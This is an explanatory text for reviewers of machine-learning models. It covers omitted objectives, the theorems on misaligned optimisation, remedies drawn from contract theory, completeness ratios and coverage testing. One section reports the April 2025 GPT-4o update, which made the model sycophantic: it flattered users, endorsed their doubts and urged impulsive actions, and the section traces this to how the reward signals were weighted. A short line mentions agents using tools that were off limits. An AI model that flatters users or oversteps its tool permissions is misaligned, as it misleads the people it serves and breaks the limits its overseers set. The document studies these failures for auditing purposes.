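Aims missing from the training objective can bias a comparison between a model and the human decisions it might replace. The people may have been pursuing several aims, while the model was trained for only one. If the comparison counts only that one, it unfairly favors the model. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias.

In a bail decision, for example, a judge chooses whether to release a defendant until trial or keep them in jail. The choice depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. A developer might train a model to predict missed court dates, but judges may also want to prevent violent crime or avoid jailing people of one race more often than another.

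In an invented example, a court has 200 defendants and room to jail half of them. If released, the 100 people in group A would miss 30 court dates and commit 1 violent crime, and the 100 in group B would miss 20 court dates and commit 6 violent crimes. The judge releases group A and the model releases group B. The model's choice leads to a third fewer missed court dates, so someone who compared only those would prefer the model.

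Let *w* be the number of missed court dates that are as bad as one violent crime. The harm from the model's choice is 20 + 6*w*, and the harm from the judge's is 30 + *w*. These are equal when *w* is 2. Anyone who thinks a violent crime is more than twice as bad as a missed court date, as nearly everyone does, should prefer the judge's choice.

A reviewer can test for omitted payoffs by scoring the model and the judges on every other harm in the records. If the model does at least as well on each of them, no way of weighting those harms can favour the judges. If it does worse on one, the reviewer can calculate the break-even weight, like the 2 above, and the people responsible can decide whether that harm deserves more weight. The reviewer can also retrain the model on a broader outcome and see whether it chooses different people. Another test is to require the model to jail no larger a share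 of any racial group than the judges did and see how much of its advantage remains.

These tests depend on what each person did after release, which the data show only for people whom a judge released. If the model would release someone who stayed in jail, nobody knows what that person would have done. One way around this is to compare lenient and strict judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, both kinds of judge see the same mix of people. The reviewer takes the 90 people released by the lenient judges and has the model choose 10 of them to jail. The remaining 80 are comparable with the 80 released by the strict judges, and the outcome is known for everyone in both groups. The method cannot assess a model that would release people whom even lenient judges jail.

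The comparison also cannot account for an aim that left no trace in the records. If judges were more lenient with defendants who had small children, and the files do not mention children, the comparison will count that leniency as a mistake. The only remedy is to ask judges what factors they weigh, which should happen as part of the specification, before anyone trains the model.

### When the model can trade the missing thing away

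The health-cost model ranked patients by cost, and it still found many of the sickest people because sick patients tend to cost more. An omission from the objective can do much more damage when a system acts on the world and can sacrifice whatever was left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically.

In their setting, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*L*</sub>. The following assumptions matter:

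- The person's true value *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute.
- A limit on resources, written *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, also rises with every attribute. Once resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute *i* has a floor *b*<sub>*i*</sub> below which it cannot fall.
- The objective names only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and rises with each of them.
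- The system keeps changing the world until it has pushed the objective as high as it can go, or upwards for ever if it has no maximum.

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose a missing attribute were still above that value. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could use to raise an attribute the objective includes. That would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

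In an invented example, two attributes share a budget, *x* + *y* = 10, and the true value is √*x* + √*y*. The objective includes only *x*, and the starting values are *x* = 4 and *y* = 6.

| *x* (the objective) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Raising *x* helps at first, and the true value peaks at (5, 5). At (6, 4) it has returned to its starting value. It then falls, slowly at first and then steeply, and about two thirds of the total loss comes in the last step, when *x* goes from 9 to 10. A team that checked the true value early would see an improvement and might conclude that the objective was good enough.

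The outcome in the first theorem is not necessarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the unnamed attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if the true value were 2*x* + *y*, putting the whole budget into *x* would be the best choice, even though the objective leaves out *y*.

The paper's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must be compact, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit of a named attribute adds less and less value while it takes more and more from the others. At least one unnamed attribute must also be able to fall low enough. In the example above, the loss stops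 at 3.16 because *y* cannot go below zero. Suppose instead that *y* can become negative, as a bank balance can, and that the true value is −e<sup>−*x*</sup> − e<sup>−*y*</sup>. The start at (4, 6) is worth about −0.02. If *y* can fall no lower than −5, maximising *x* brings the true value down to about −148, and if *y* can fall to −10, the true value drops to about −22,000.

A system that recommends online content illustrates the result. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and all four compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. As the system optimizes this objective, true value rises, levels off and then drops. The same thing happens whichever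 two of the four attributes the objective includes.

Real systems often break these assumptions in ways that weaken the result. Developers stop training long before the objective reaches its limit. Many things that people want also rise together, whereas the theorems assume that a system can always gain by giving up something the objective doesn't name. The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so a reviewer cannot use them to determine whether a particular product has passed its peak. They do give the reviewer a reason to ask, for each item that the audit marks absent, whether the system can score higher by using that item up. A model that predicts pneumonia deaths cannot, but a recommender can use up its users' time, and an agent can use up someone's disk space or money.

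### Remedies and their limits

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that adding the missing items to the objective will never be enough. They draw on decades of work by economists and lawyers on the same problem with contracts. People who draft a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for the ones they can foresee takes time and money. They also leave out terms that a court could not check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers of objectives face close equivalents of all these difficulties, and conclude that gaps in objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers therefore need to work out how to use an objective they know is incomplete.

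One answer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective does not name. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain for the person, provided the objective values the named attributes as the person does. But the designers would have to protect many things that they have not managed to write down. Researchers have tried penalising all changes to the world instead, but a useful system has to change something. Forbidding changes to unnamed attributes can also prevent any improvement. In the example, the whole budget is in use at (4, 6), so a system that may not change *y* cannot raise *x*.

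Another approach is to keep revising the objective. People check the state of the world at regular intervals, then give the system a new objective or switch it off. At each check, they choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, one more unit of *x* initially adds about 1/(2√*x*) = 0.25, while one more unit of *y* adds about 0.20. The right objective is therefore to increase *x* until it reaches 5, where the two gains are equal. People should then switch the system off.

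The proof that this works relies on demanding conditions. The system must not waste resources, so it may reduce an unnamed attribute only to raise a named one. Without that condition, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch the system off at once and gain nothing. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check. If the first check in the example comes when *x* is already 9, the true value has fallen from 4.45 to 4.00. People must also be able to see the attributes they left out, although they often left them out because nobody could measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but the combination requires the assumptions of both.

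Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another remedy from the study of contracts. An owner who cannot specify a manager's duties may do best to sell the manager the firm, since the manager then bears all the consequences. The equivalent for a model is to reward it for broad results as well as for its own task. The reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network might also depend on the network's size, advertising income and bad publicity. They mention Google's software that labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all these measures. But broad results arrive late and have many causes, so it is hard to tell from them which label was wrong. They are also proxies, and a company's income can rise while its users are worse off.

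Rewarding the measurable part of a job less can also help. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get teaching aimed at the test, so a fixed salary may produce a better education. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers want it to leave room for other drivers, because courtesy is harder to measure than speed. Some measurable outcomes may be better left out of the objective entirely. Weakening a reward gives up some visible performance for a benefit that is hard to measure, which also makes it hard to know how far to weaken the reward.

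To deal with what a training objective leaves out, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favour building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that as a penalty. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks round the vase because law and custom fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not want designers to write the norms in, because norms vary too much. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, breaking a vase is acceptable, except perhaps when the vase is sacred.

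This proposal looks more practical than it did in 2018 because language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn. It still covers only rules that an outsider could guess. The agents in AM-Bench could not have inferred from social norms which tools were off limits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, giving users pleasing answers even when these were bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

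In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows OpenAI's published specification and pleases users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of them and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

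An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total score is the main signal plus *w* times the user rating, so the frank answer wins as long as *w* is below 0.75. Two changes that each add 0.4 to *w* will both pass when tested alone, but the flattering answer wins when they are combined. A reviewer who records only which items the objective includes would miss this, because honesty was in the objective before and after. The reviewer also has to record the weights and repeat the audit on the combined update.

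Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the product. These measures are close to the signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up would be expected to do well on them, so the trial could not show whether the answers users approved of were still good for them. The Society of Actuaries' comparison had the same weakness when it judged models that predict cost by how well they predicted it.

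No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's specification explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable test results instead.

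Users noticed quickly, and by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and went back to the earlier version over the following day. This is an example of the remedy of watching and revising, and it worked within days because flattery is easy to see in a single conversation. A harm that builds up over months, such as dependence on the model, would probably be much harder to detect in the first weekend.

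OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it would revise how it collects feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

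Both accounts come from OpenAI, which called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and gave no measurements. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal and how much from the rest of the update. The sycophancy test is a clear improvement, but it covers only one behaviour, which OpenAI now knows about. The promise to block a release on testers' judgement covers more, because testers can object to something for which nobody has written a test. It is also harder to keep, because managers would have to delay a model that users like when a few colleagues have a bad feeling about it.

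## Measuring how much of the predictable pattern a model captures

Once a reviewer is satisfied with a model's target, they can ask how much of the target's predictable pattern the model has learned. The size of the model's error does not show this, because some targets are more predictable than others. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. An accuracy of 55% is a striking success when predicting whether a share price will rise, because past prices contain little information about future ones. The same accuracy would be very poor for the movement of the Earth, which the masses and positions of the sun and planets almost completely determine.

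### Two sources of error

A model's error comes partly from patterns it misses and partly from noise, which is whatever the features leave undetermined. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, but a model that uses only the records must make the same prediction for both. Statisticians call the error from noise irreducible, but it is irreducible only for a given set of features. Measuring something else about the two patients might explain the difference.

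With squared errors, the two parts add up exactly. Let *Y* be the outcome, *f*(*X*) the model's prediction for a case with features *X*, and *f*\*(*X*) the true average outcome of all cases with those features, which is the best possible prediction. Then

average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average of (*Y* − *f*\*(*X*))² + average of (*f*\*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))².

The gap between *Y* and *f*\* is noise, which is the same for every model. The gap between *f*\* and *f* is the pattern that this model misses.

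*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two yes/no features and a model that predicts 0.5 × (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>).

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Model's prediction | True chance in problem A | True chance in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
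| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the model's average squared error is 0.125 in both problems. In problem A no model with these features can do better, because the predictions already equal the true chances, but in problem B a better model would have an error of 0.045. Someone who knew only the 0.125 error could not tell whether more work on the model was worthwhile.

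### The completeness ratio

To separate the two cases, Fudenberg and colleagues compare the improvement a model has made with the improvement that was possible:

completeness ratio = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a rule that takes no skill, such as guessing at random. The model error is the model's average error on data kept out of training. The best achievable error is the lowest error any model could reach with the same features, and this remaining error is called noise. A ratio of 0 means the model does no better than the naive rule, and a ratio of 1 means only noise remains.

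In the example, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. The model's ratio is therefore 0.125 / 0.125 = 100% in problem A and 0.125 / 0.205 = 61% in problem B.

When errors are squared and the naive rule always predicts the overall average, the ratio equals the model's *R*² (the share of the variation in an outcome that the model explains) divided by the highest *R*² possible with those features. A model with a low *R*² can therefore still be complete, if no model using the same features could achieve a higher one.

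### Estimating the best achievable error

The best achievable error must be estimated from the data, and the simplest method is table lookup. Each distinct combination of feature values gets a row in a table, and the prediction for that row is the average outcome of its training cases. This method requires no assumptions about how the features relate to the outcome, so with enough cases in each row, its predictions come close to *f*\*.

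Because a table can overfit like any other model, Fudenberg and colleagues measure all three errors by tenfold cross-validation:

1. Split the data at random into ten equal parts.
2. Set one part aside, and use the other nine to fit the model and fill in the table.
3. Measure the errors of the naive rule, the model and the table on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been the test set once, then average the ten results.

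They applied this to a data set in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible payouts. For each lottery, a student stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to it, which produced 8,906 valuations. The features were the two payouts and the probability. The naive rule used the lottery's expected value as its prediction of each valuation, and the lookup table had 50 rows with about 178 valuations each.

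| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Table lookup | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility theory allows an extra franc to be worth less to people who already have more. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. Its ratio is (103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 35.38 / 38.23, or just over 92%. Most of the remaining error of 68.43 arises because the students put different values on the same lottery, and a model given only the lottery must predict one figure for all of them.

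The result for expected utility is less certain because it comes from the 2019 draft, where the printed formulas produce a utility instead of a sum of money. That draft gave prospect theory an error of 67.38 and a ratio of 95%. The 2021 version corrects the formula for prospect theory but gives no new figure for expected utility in its main results.

Table lookup works only if each row has enough cases. Fudenberg and colleagues checked this by repeating the calculation on random parts of the lottery data. The table's error was 69.47 with a tenth of the data, 65.68 with half and 65.58 with all of it, so more data would hardly have lowered it. An average of many decision trees, which works better with small samples, had almost the same error, 65.65.

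Most AI models have far too many features for such a table. The pneumonia models used 46 findings, and even if each had been a yes/no answer, the table would have needed about 70 trillion rows, while the data covered only 14,199 patients. A reviewer can instead use the most accurate flexible model available. Its error will usually be above the true minimum, which makes the model under review look more complete than it is, so the resulting ratio is an upper limit on completeness. For example, each of the eight pneumonia models would have scored close to 100% against the best of them.

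### Easy and hard problems

Fudenberg and colleagues also studied how people play a game the first time they see it. Each player chooses one of three actions, and the features are the game's 18 payoffs. They tested the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they think. In these games, the model always predicts the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. Guessing a player's action at random is wrong two thirds of the time.

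| Games | Model's error rate | Best achievable error rate | Completeness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is worse than another whatever the opponent does (359 games) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The players could earn much more in total than this reasoning leads them to (161 games) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| One action is clearly best against a random opponent (175 games) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The model captures the same share of the predictable pattern in games where players could gain by cooperating as in games without a dominated action. Its error rate is lower in the cooperative games (0.44 compared with 0.49) because people's choices there are easier to predict. In games where one action clearly stands out, there is almost no predictable pattern left for the model to capture. A single ratio for all the games would have hidden this, so it is worth calculating the ratio separately for each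 kind of case that matters in the specification.

The third task shows how small the achievable improvement can be. People recruited online wrote 21,975 strings of eight coin flips that were meant to look random. They were told they would be paid only if a program failed to identify the strings as human-written. People who try this tend to switch between heads and tails too often. The models had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, and the better of two psychological models reduced this to 0.2492, a gain of 0.0008. A lookup table with a row for each of the 128 possible openings reached 0.2441, a gain of only 0.0059. The model's ratio is therefore 0.0008/0.0059, or about 14%.

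That 14% is rough because the standard error of the model's result is 0.0007, almost as large as the gain. Moving the result by one standard error either way changes the ratio to about 2% or 25%. The table's error is also slightly above the true minimum. Each of the table's predictions is an average of *n* training cases, and chance variation in that average adds about 1/*n* of the noise to the table's error. With about 155 training cases per row, that is 0.244 / 155 ≈ 0.0016, so the true minimum is probably nearer 0.2425 and the ratio nearer 11%. With a fifth of the data, the same calculation gives a table error of 0.2504, which is what the 2019 draft reports. At that size the table does worse than always guessing 0.5, so a reviewer who relied on it would conclude that there was no pattern to find.

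### Improving the model or finding new features

When the ratio is low and the error is too high for the intended use, the features contain a pattern that the model has missed, and the first thing to try is a better model. Smaller lookup tables can help locate the missed pattern. In the coin-flip task, an eight-row table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips captured 59% of the achievable improvement, and a table that used only the last four of those flips captured 36%. Both did much better than the psychological models, so part of what those models missed must be quite simple.

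A model with a high ratio and a high error needs new features. If a lender's model already makes full use of a loan's interest rate and length, another model using the same two features will not predict much better. The lender might have to record something else about its offers, such as the words used to describe them.

In the lottery data, a model that uses only the two amounts and the probability could improve on prospect theory's error of 68.43 by at most 2.85. Fudenberg and colleagues added a new feature by sorting the students into three groups based on their answers to five of the lotteries. They then fitted prospect theory to each group separately, and the error on the other 45 lotteries was 57.14, about 11 lower than before. The lowest achievable error with these groups was 55.45, so prospect theory was again nearly complete, at 96%. The comparison between the two prospect theory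 errors is approximate, because this test used a different split of the data and the errors have standard errors of about 7.2 and 6.3. The new minimum applies only to this way of grouping people, and a better one might lower it further.

### What changes the ratio

A model's ratio can fall when someone measures a useful new feature, because the best achievable error drops while the unchanged model's error stays the same. For example, the original version of prospect theory would score roughly 73% instead of 92% against the minimum error of 55.45 for grouped students.

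The ratio also depends on which cases are in the data, as the three sets of games show, and on how the reviewer measures error. The cognitive hierarchy model scored 68% on two of those sets when the task was only to predict the most likely action. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang used it to predict the probability of each action in a somewhat different set of games, and it scored 43.6%. A version that allows for players making mistakes, more often when the payoffs are close, scored 72.9%. A reviewer should use the error measure that matches the specification. If a missed death is worse than a false alarm, all three errors in the formula should give missed deaths more weight.

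The ratio is also easy to inflate by choosing a very poor naive rule, which makes any model look good. If the naive error in the lottery task had been 300, prospect theory's ratio would have been 99% with the same predictions. Anyone who reports a completeness ratio should also report the three errors used to calculate it.

### When a model can fit anything

A lookup table is 100% complete by definition, because it can represent any relationship between the features and the outcome. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) note that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its fit to the actual data is no evidence that it describes how people behave. Prospect theory's ratio could be high because the theory is this flexible.

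*How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* tests this by fitting models to invented data. The researchers first decide which data sets count as reasonable. For the lotteries, the average valuation must lie between the two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or a better chance of the larger prize must have a higher value. They draw 1,000 data sets at random from all those that meet these conditions, fit the model to each as closely as possible, and calculate

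restrictiveness = average error of the fitted model / average error of the naive rule.

A model with a restrictiveness of 0 can fit all the invented data perfectly, and one with a restrictiveness of 1 fits it no better than the naive rule. Subtracting restrictiveness from 1 gives the share of the naive rule's error that the model removes on invented data. Researchers can compare this share with the model's completeness ratio on real data.

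| Model | Restrictiveness | Share removed on invented data | Completeness ratio on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (lotteries) | 0.28 | 72% | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion (lotteries) | 0.47 | 53% | 27% |
| Cognitive hierarchy (games) | 0.992 | 1% | 44% |
| One-step reasoning with mistakes (games) | 0.970 | 3% | 73% |

The lottery figures are for the 25 lotteries in which people could only gain. Prospect theory captures 95% of the predictable pattern in the real choices, but this is less impressive than it looks because the theory would have captured 72% of the pattern in almost any sensible behaviour. The last model in the table assumes that players usually choose what pays best against a random opponent but sometimes make mistakes. Its 73% is stronger evidence about how people behave, because the model could hardly fit the invented data at all. Disappointment aversion,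 a theory in which people especially dislike results worse than the certain payment they would have accepted, does worse on the real students than on the invented ones because the many behaviours it rules out include much of what the students did.

The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of a model's flexibility. This version of prospect theory has only three. The parameter that bends the weighting of probabilities improves the fit considerably and makes the theory only slightly less restrictive. The one that raises or lowers all the weights makes the theory much more flexible but barely improves the fit. Flexibility also depends on the test cases. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for a set of lotteries with three possible outcomes and 0.83 for a set with six, so a good fit on those sets would be stronger evidence for the theory.

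If people use a model only on cases like those in its data, its flexibility does no harm as long as its error on held-out cases is low. Flexibility can be a problem when they use the model elsewhere, because a very flexible model may have learned details of one data set that do not hold in another. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang cite a study of similar lottery predictions in which highly flexible models carried over to new settings less well than economic models. Large neural networks can fit almost any data, so a high completeness ratio is weak evidence that they will work in new conditions.

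### Combining fit and flexibility

With two separate scores, it is often unclear which model to choose. Prospect theory fits the lottery data better than disappointment aversion and is less restrictive, and Fudenberg, Gao and Liang leave the trade-off to the analyst's judgement. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, proposes a single score. It treats a model as a way of recording data in shorter form and prefers the model that gives the shortest record:

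description length = −log(*P*) + log(*S*).

Here *P* is the highest probability that the model can give to the observed data by adjusting its parameters, so a better fit makes the description shorter. *S* is the sum of the highest probabilities the model can give to each data set that could have occurred, adjusting its parameters separately for each one. A model that could have fitted many different results has a larger *S* and so receives a larger penalty.

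If a coin is flipped twice, there are four possible results. In one model the coin is fair, and in the other it can have any bias. The fair-coin model gives each result a probability of 0.25, so *S* is 1 and the penalty is zero. The flexible model can give two heads a probability of 1 if its bias is set so that the coin always lands heads, and likewise for two tails. The highest probability it can give either mixed result is 0.25. Its *S* is therefore 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and its penalty is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

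| Observed flips | Fair coin | Any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1.39 | 0 + 0.92 = 0.92 |
| A head, then a tail | 1.39 | 1.39 + 0.92 = 2.30 |

The flexible model wins if both flips are heads and loses if they differ, although it never fits worse than the fair coin.

Cueva tested the score on simulated valuations of 50 lotteries. Half of the data sets came from a version of expected utility theory and half from a rival theory in which people distort probabilities but value money in proportion to its amount. Each theory has two parameters, but the rival theory is much more flexible, with a penalty of 5.12 compared with 1.88 for expected utility. When the data came from the rival theory, every method selected it at least 99% of the time. When the data came from expected utility, AIC and BIC, two standard methods that penalise only the number of parameters, selected it 48% of the time, cross-validation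 68% and description length 99%.

The 68% matters because the completeness ratio relies on cross-validated errors. When two models have similar ratios, the higher one may only reflect greater flexibility. In the real Zurich data, simpler models that distort only the probabilities scored better on description length than the richer versions of prospect theory.

This score is hard to use for reviewing large AI models. The model must assign a probability to every possible data set, and summing these is usually impossible without an approximation that depends on further conditions. Cueva's simulations also had the true model among the candidates every time, which a reviewer cannot count on.

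### What a perfect ratio leaves open

All three errors in the completeness ratio are errors in predicting the same outcome. If that outcome is the wrong target, as medical cost was for the care-management programme, a ratio of 100% means only that the model predicts the wrong target as well as possible.

The three errors also depend on the same features. If an important fact is missing from the records, its effect is counted as noise that no model could predict. A reviewer can suspect a missing feature when the best achievable error is high, but the size of that error does not show whether a feature is missing or which one it is. For example, the students' valuations differed partly because the students belonged to recognisable groups, but those differences looked like chance until someone formed the groups.

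The ratio also does not apply to conditions outside the data. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a shop's sales records in which only firms changed the prices. A model could capture everything predictable in those records and still be wrong about the effect of a new sales tax, because customers may react differently when the government raises the price. The lookup table does not help, because it has no rows for unrecorded situations.

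## Checking which conditions of use the data and tests cover

To find situations missing from a model's data, a reviewer needs a list of conditions from another source, such as the operating domain in the specification.

### Turning the operating domain into a table

1. Break the operating domain into factors and give each factor a few values. A factor is anything about a situation that could affect how well the model works. It need not be a feature. A camera-based model has no input called "dusk", but dusk changes every image it receives. The counting methods below work only on separate values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out, so the reviewer has to cut quantities such as speed into ranges. The best place for a cut is where the task gets harder.
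2. Strike out combinations that cannot occur, such as snow at 30°C, and write down why. Rare combinations stay in. So do combinations outside the operating domain that the system could still run into, because it has to recognise them and stop or hand over.
3. Count the examples of each remaining combination, separately for the training data and the tests.
4. Deal with each gap. The developer can collect or stage the missing examples, narrow the operating domain, or record a reason for leaving the gap open, with the name of the person who accepted it.

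### Counting combinations

Most of the vocabulary for step 3 comes from software testing, in particular from work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, set out several ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers a program's possible inputs. Choose any *t* factors and one value for each, and the result is a *t*-way combination. Then

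*t*-way coverage = valid *t*-way combinations that appear at least once / all valid *t*-way combinations.

With *t* = 1 this is single-factor coverage, with *t* = 2 it is pairwise coverage, and anything above that is higher-order coverage.

As an invented example, suppose a self-driving car's operating domain has four factors:

- surface: dry, wet or flooded
- light: day, dusk or night
- speed limit: under 40 mph, or 40 and over
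- traffic: light or heavy

That makes 10 single values and 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 full combinations. The reviewer counts the pairs of values by multiplying the numbers of values for every two factors and adding up the results: 9 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 37. Doing the same for every three factors gives 60 triples. All of these combinations can occur, so the reviewer strikes none out.

Here is a test set of nine drives.

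| Test | Surface | Light | Speed limit | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | 40 and over | Light |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Under 40 | Heavy |
| 3 | Dry | Night | 40 and over | Heavy |
| 4 | Wet | Day | Under 40 | Heavy |
| 5 | Wet | Dusk | 40 and over | Light |
| 6 | Wet | Night | 40 and over | Light |
| 7 | Flooded | Day | Under 40 | Light |
| 8 | Flooded | Dusk | Under 40 | Heavy |
| 9 | Flooded | Night | Under 40 | Light |

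Every value appears in at least one test, so single-factor coverage is 100%. The tests also cover 36 of the 37 pairs. The missing pair, a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph or more, is arguably the most dangerous in the table, because a fast car has less time to react to water. Flooded roads have already led to one robotaxi recall. Changing the speed limit in test 7 would cover all 37 pairs without adding a drive. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because surface and light alone form nine pairs and each test can include only one of them.

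The next table compares this set with three others.

| Test set | Single values | Pairs | Triples | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests that use each value at least once | 100% | 46% | 20% | 8% |
| Seven tests that change one condition at a time | 100% | 65% | 37% | 19% |
| The nine tests above | 100% | 97% | 55% | 25% |
| All 30 combinations without a fast flooded road | 100% | 97% | 92% | 83% |

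Single-factor coverage would show that nobody had tested at dusk. But three tests are enough to bring it to 100%, and they can still leave more than half the pairs of conditions untested.

The seven tests in the second row start from an easy drive (dry, day, under 40, light traffic) and change one condition each time. Many people test this way without thinking about it. The method never combines two difficult conditions, so the tests include a flooded road and a night drive but no flooded road at night. For ordinary software, it can find more faults than you would expect from its coverage. Kuhn and his co-authors cite a study of five programs containing 128 deliberate faults, in which the method found as many faults as tests built to cover pairs of conditions.

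Pairwise coverage reveals the gap at the fast flooded road, but not a missing combination of three conditions. The nine tests include a flooded road at night, heavy traffic at night, and heavy traffic on a flooded road, but no test has all three conditions. Pairwise coverage is also the same for the nine tests as for the 30 in the last row, so only the higher-order counts show how much more thorough the larger set is.

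The coverage percentage gives every pair of conditions the same weight, so 97% can seem nearly complete even when the missing 3% includes the pair most likely to cause a death. A reviewer should ask for the list of missing pairs as well as the percentage.

The percentage a developer reports also depends on which measure of coverage they use. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four yes/no factors and four tests. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. But only two of the six pairs of factors, or 33%, have all four of their value pairs in the tests. For the nine drives, the first measure is 97% and the second is 83%.

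Testers often stop at combinations of two or three conditions because studies of software failures found that few faults need more than two conditions to appear. Those studies looked at programs that people wrote, where a fault may be in a line of code that runs only when two particular conditions hold. A neural network combines all its inputs at once, and nobody has shown that its failures follow the same pattern.

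Even careful engineers leave out pairs of values when they don't count which ones their tests cover. Kuhn and his co-authors describe three spacecraft systems, each with more than 7,000 tests that engineers had designed for normal operation, faults and performance. The tests for one system, which had 82 factors, missed at least one combination of values for 18% of the pairs of factors. According to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft missed about 6% of all pairs of values, while a set of open-source tests for TLS, which encrypts web traffic, missed more than half.

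### What the counts leave out

These measures count a combination as covered if it appears once, but a model usually needs many examples. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained models to add two digits shown side by side. They coloured 90% of the images of two ones red, and the models then tended to get the remaining grey images of two ones wrong. A pairwise count of left digit, right digit and colour would have shown some missing pairs, such as a three in red, but not this problem, because every pair in a grey image of two ones is common. Two ones appear together, mostly in red, and each appears in grey beside other digits. Only the combination of all three is rare, and a three-way count would have marked it as covered because it does appear. The table should therefore give the number of examples in each cell, and the reviewer should set a minimum.

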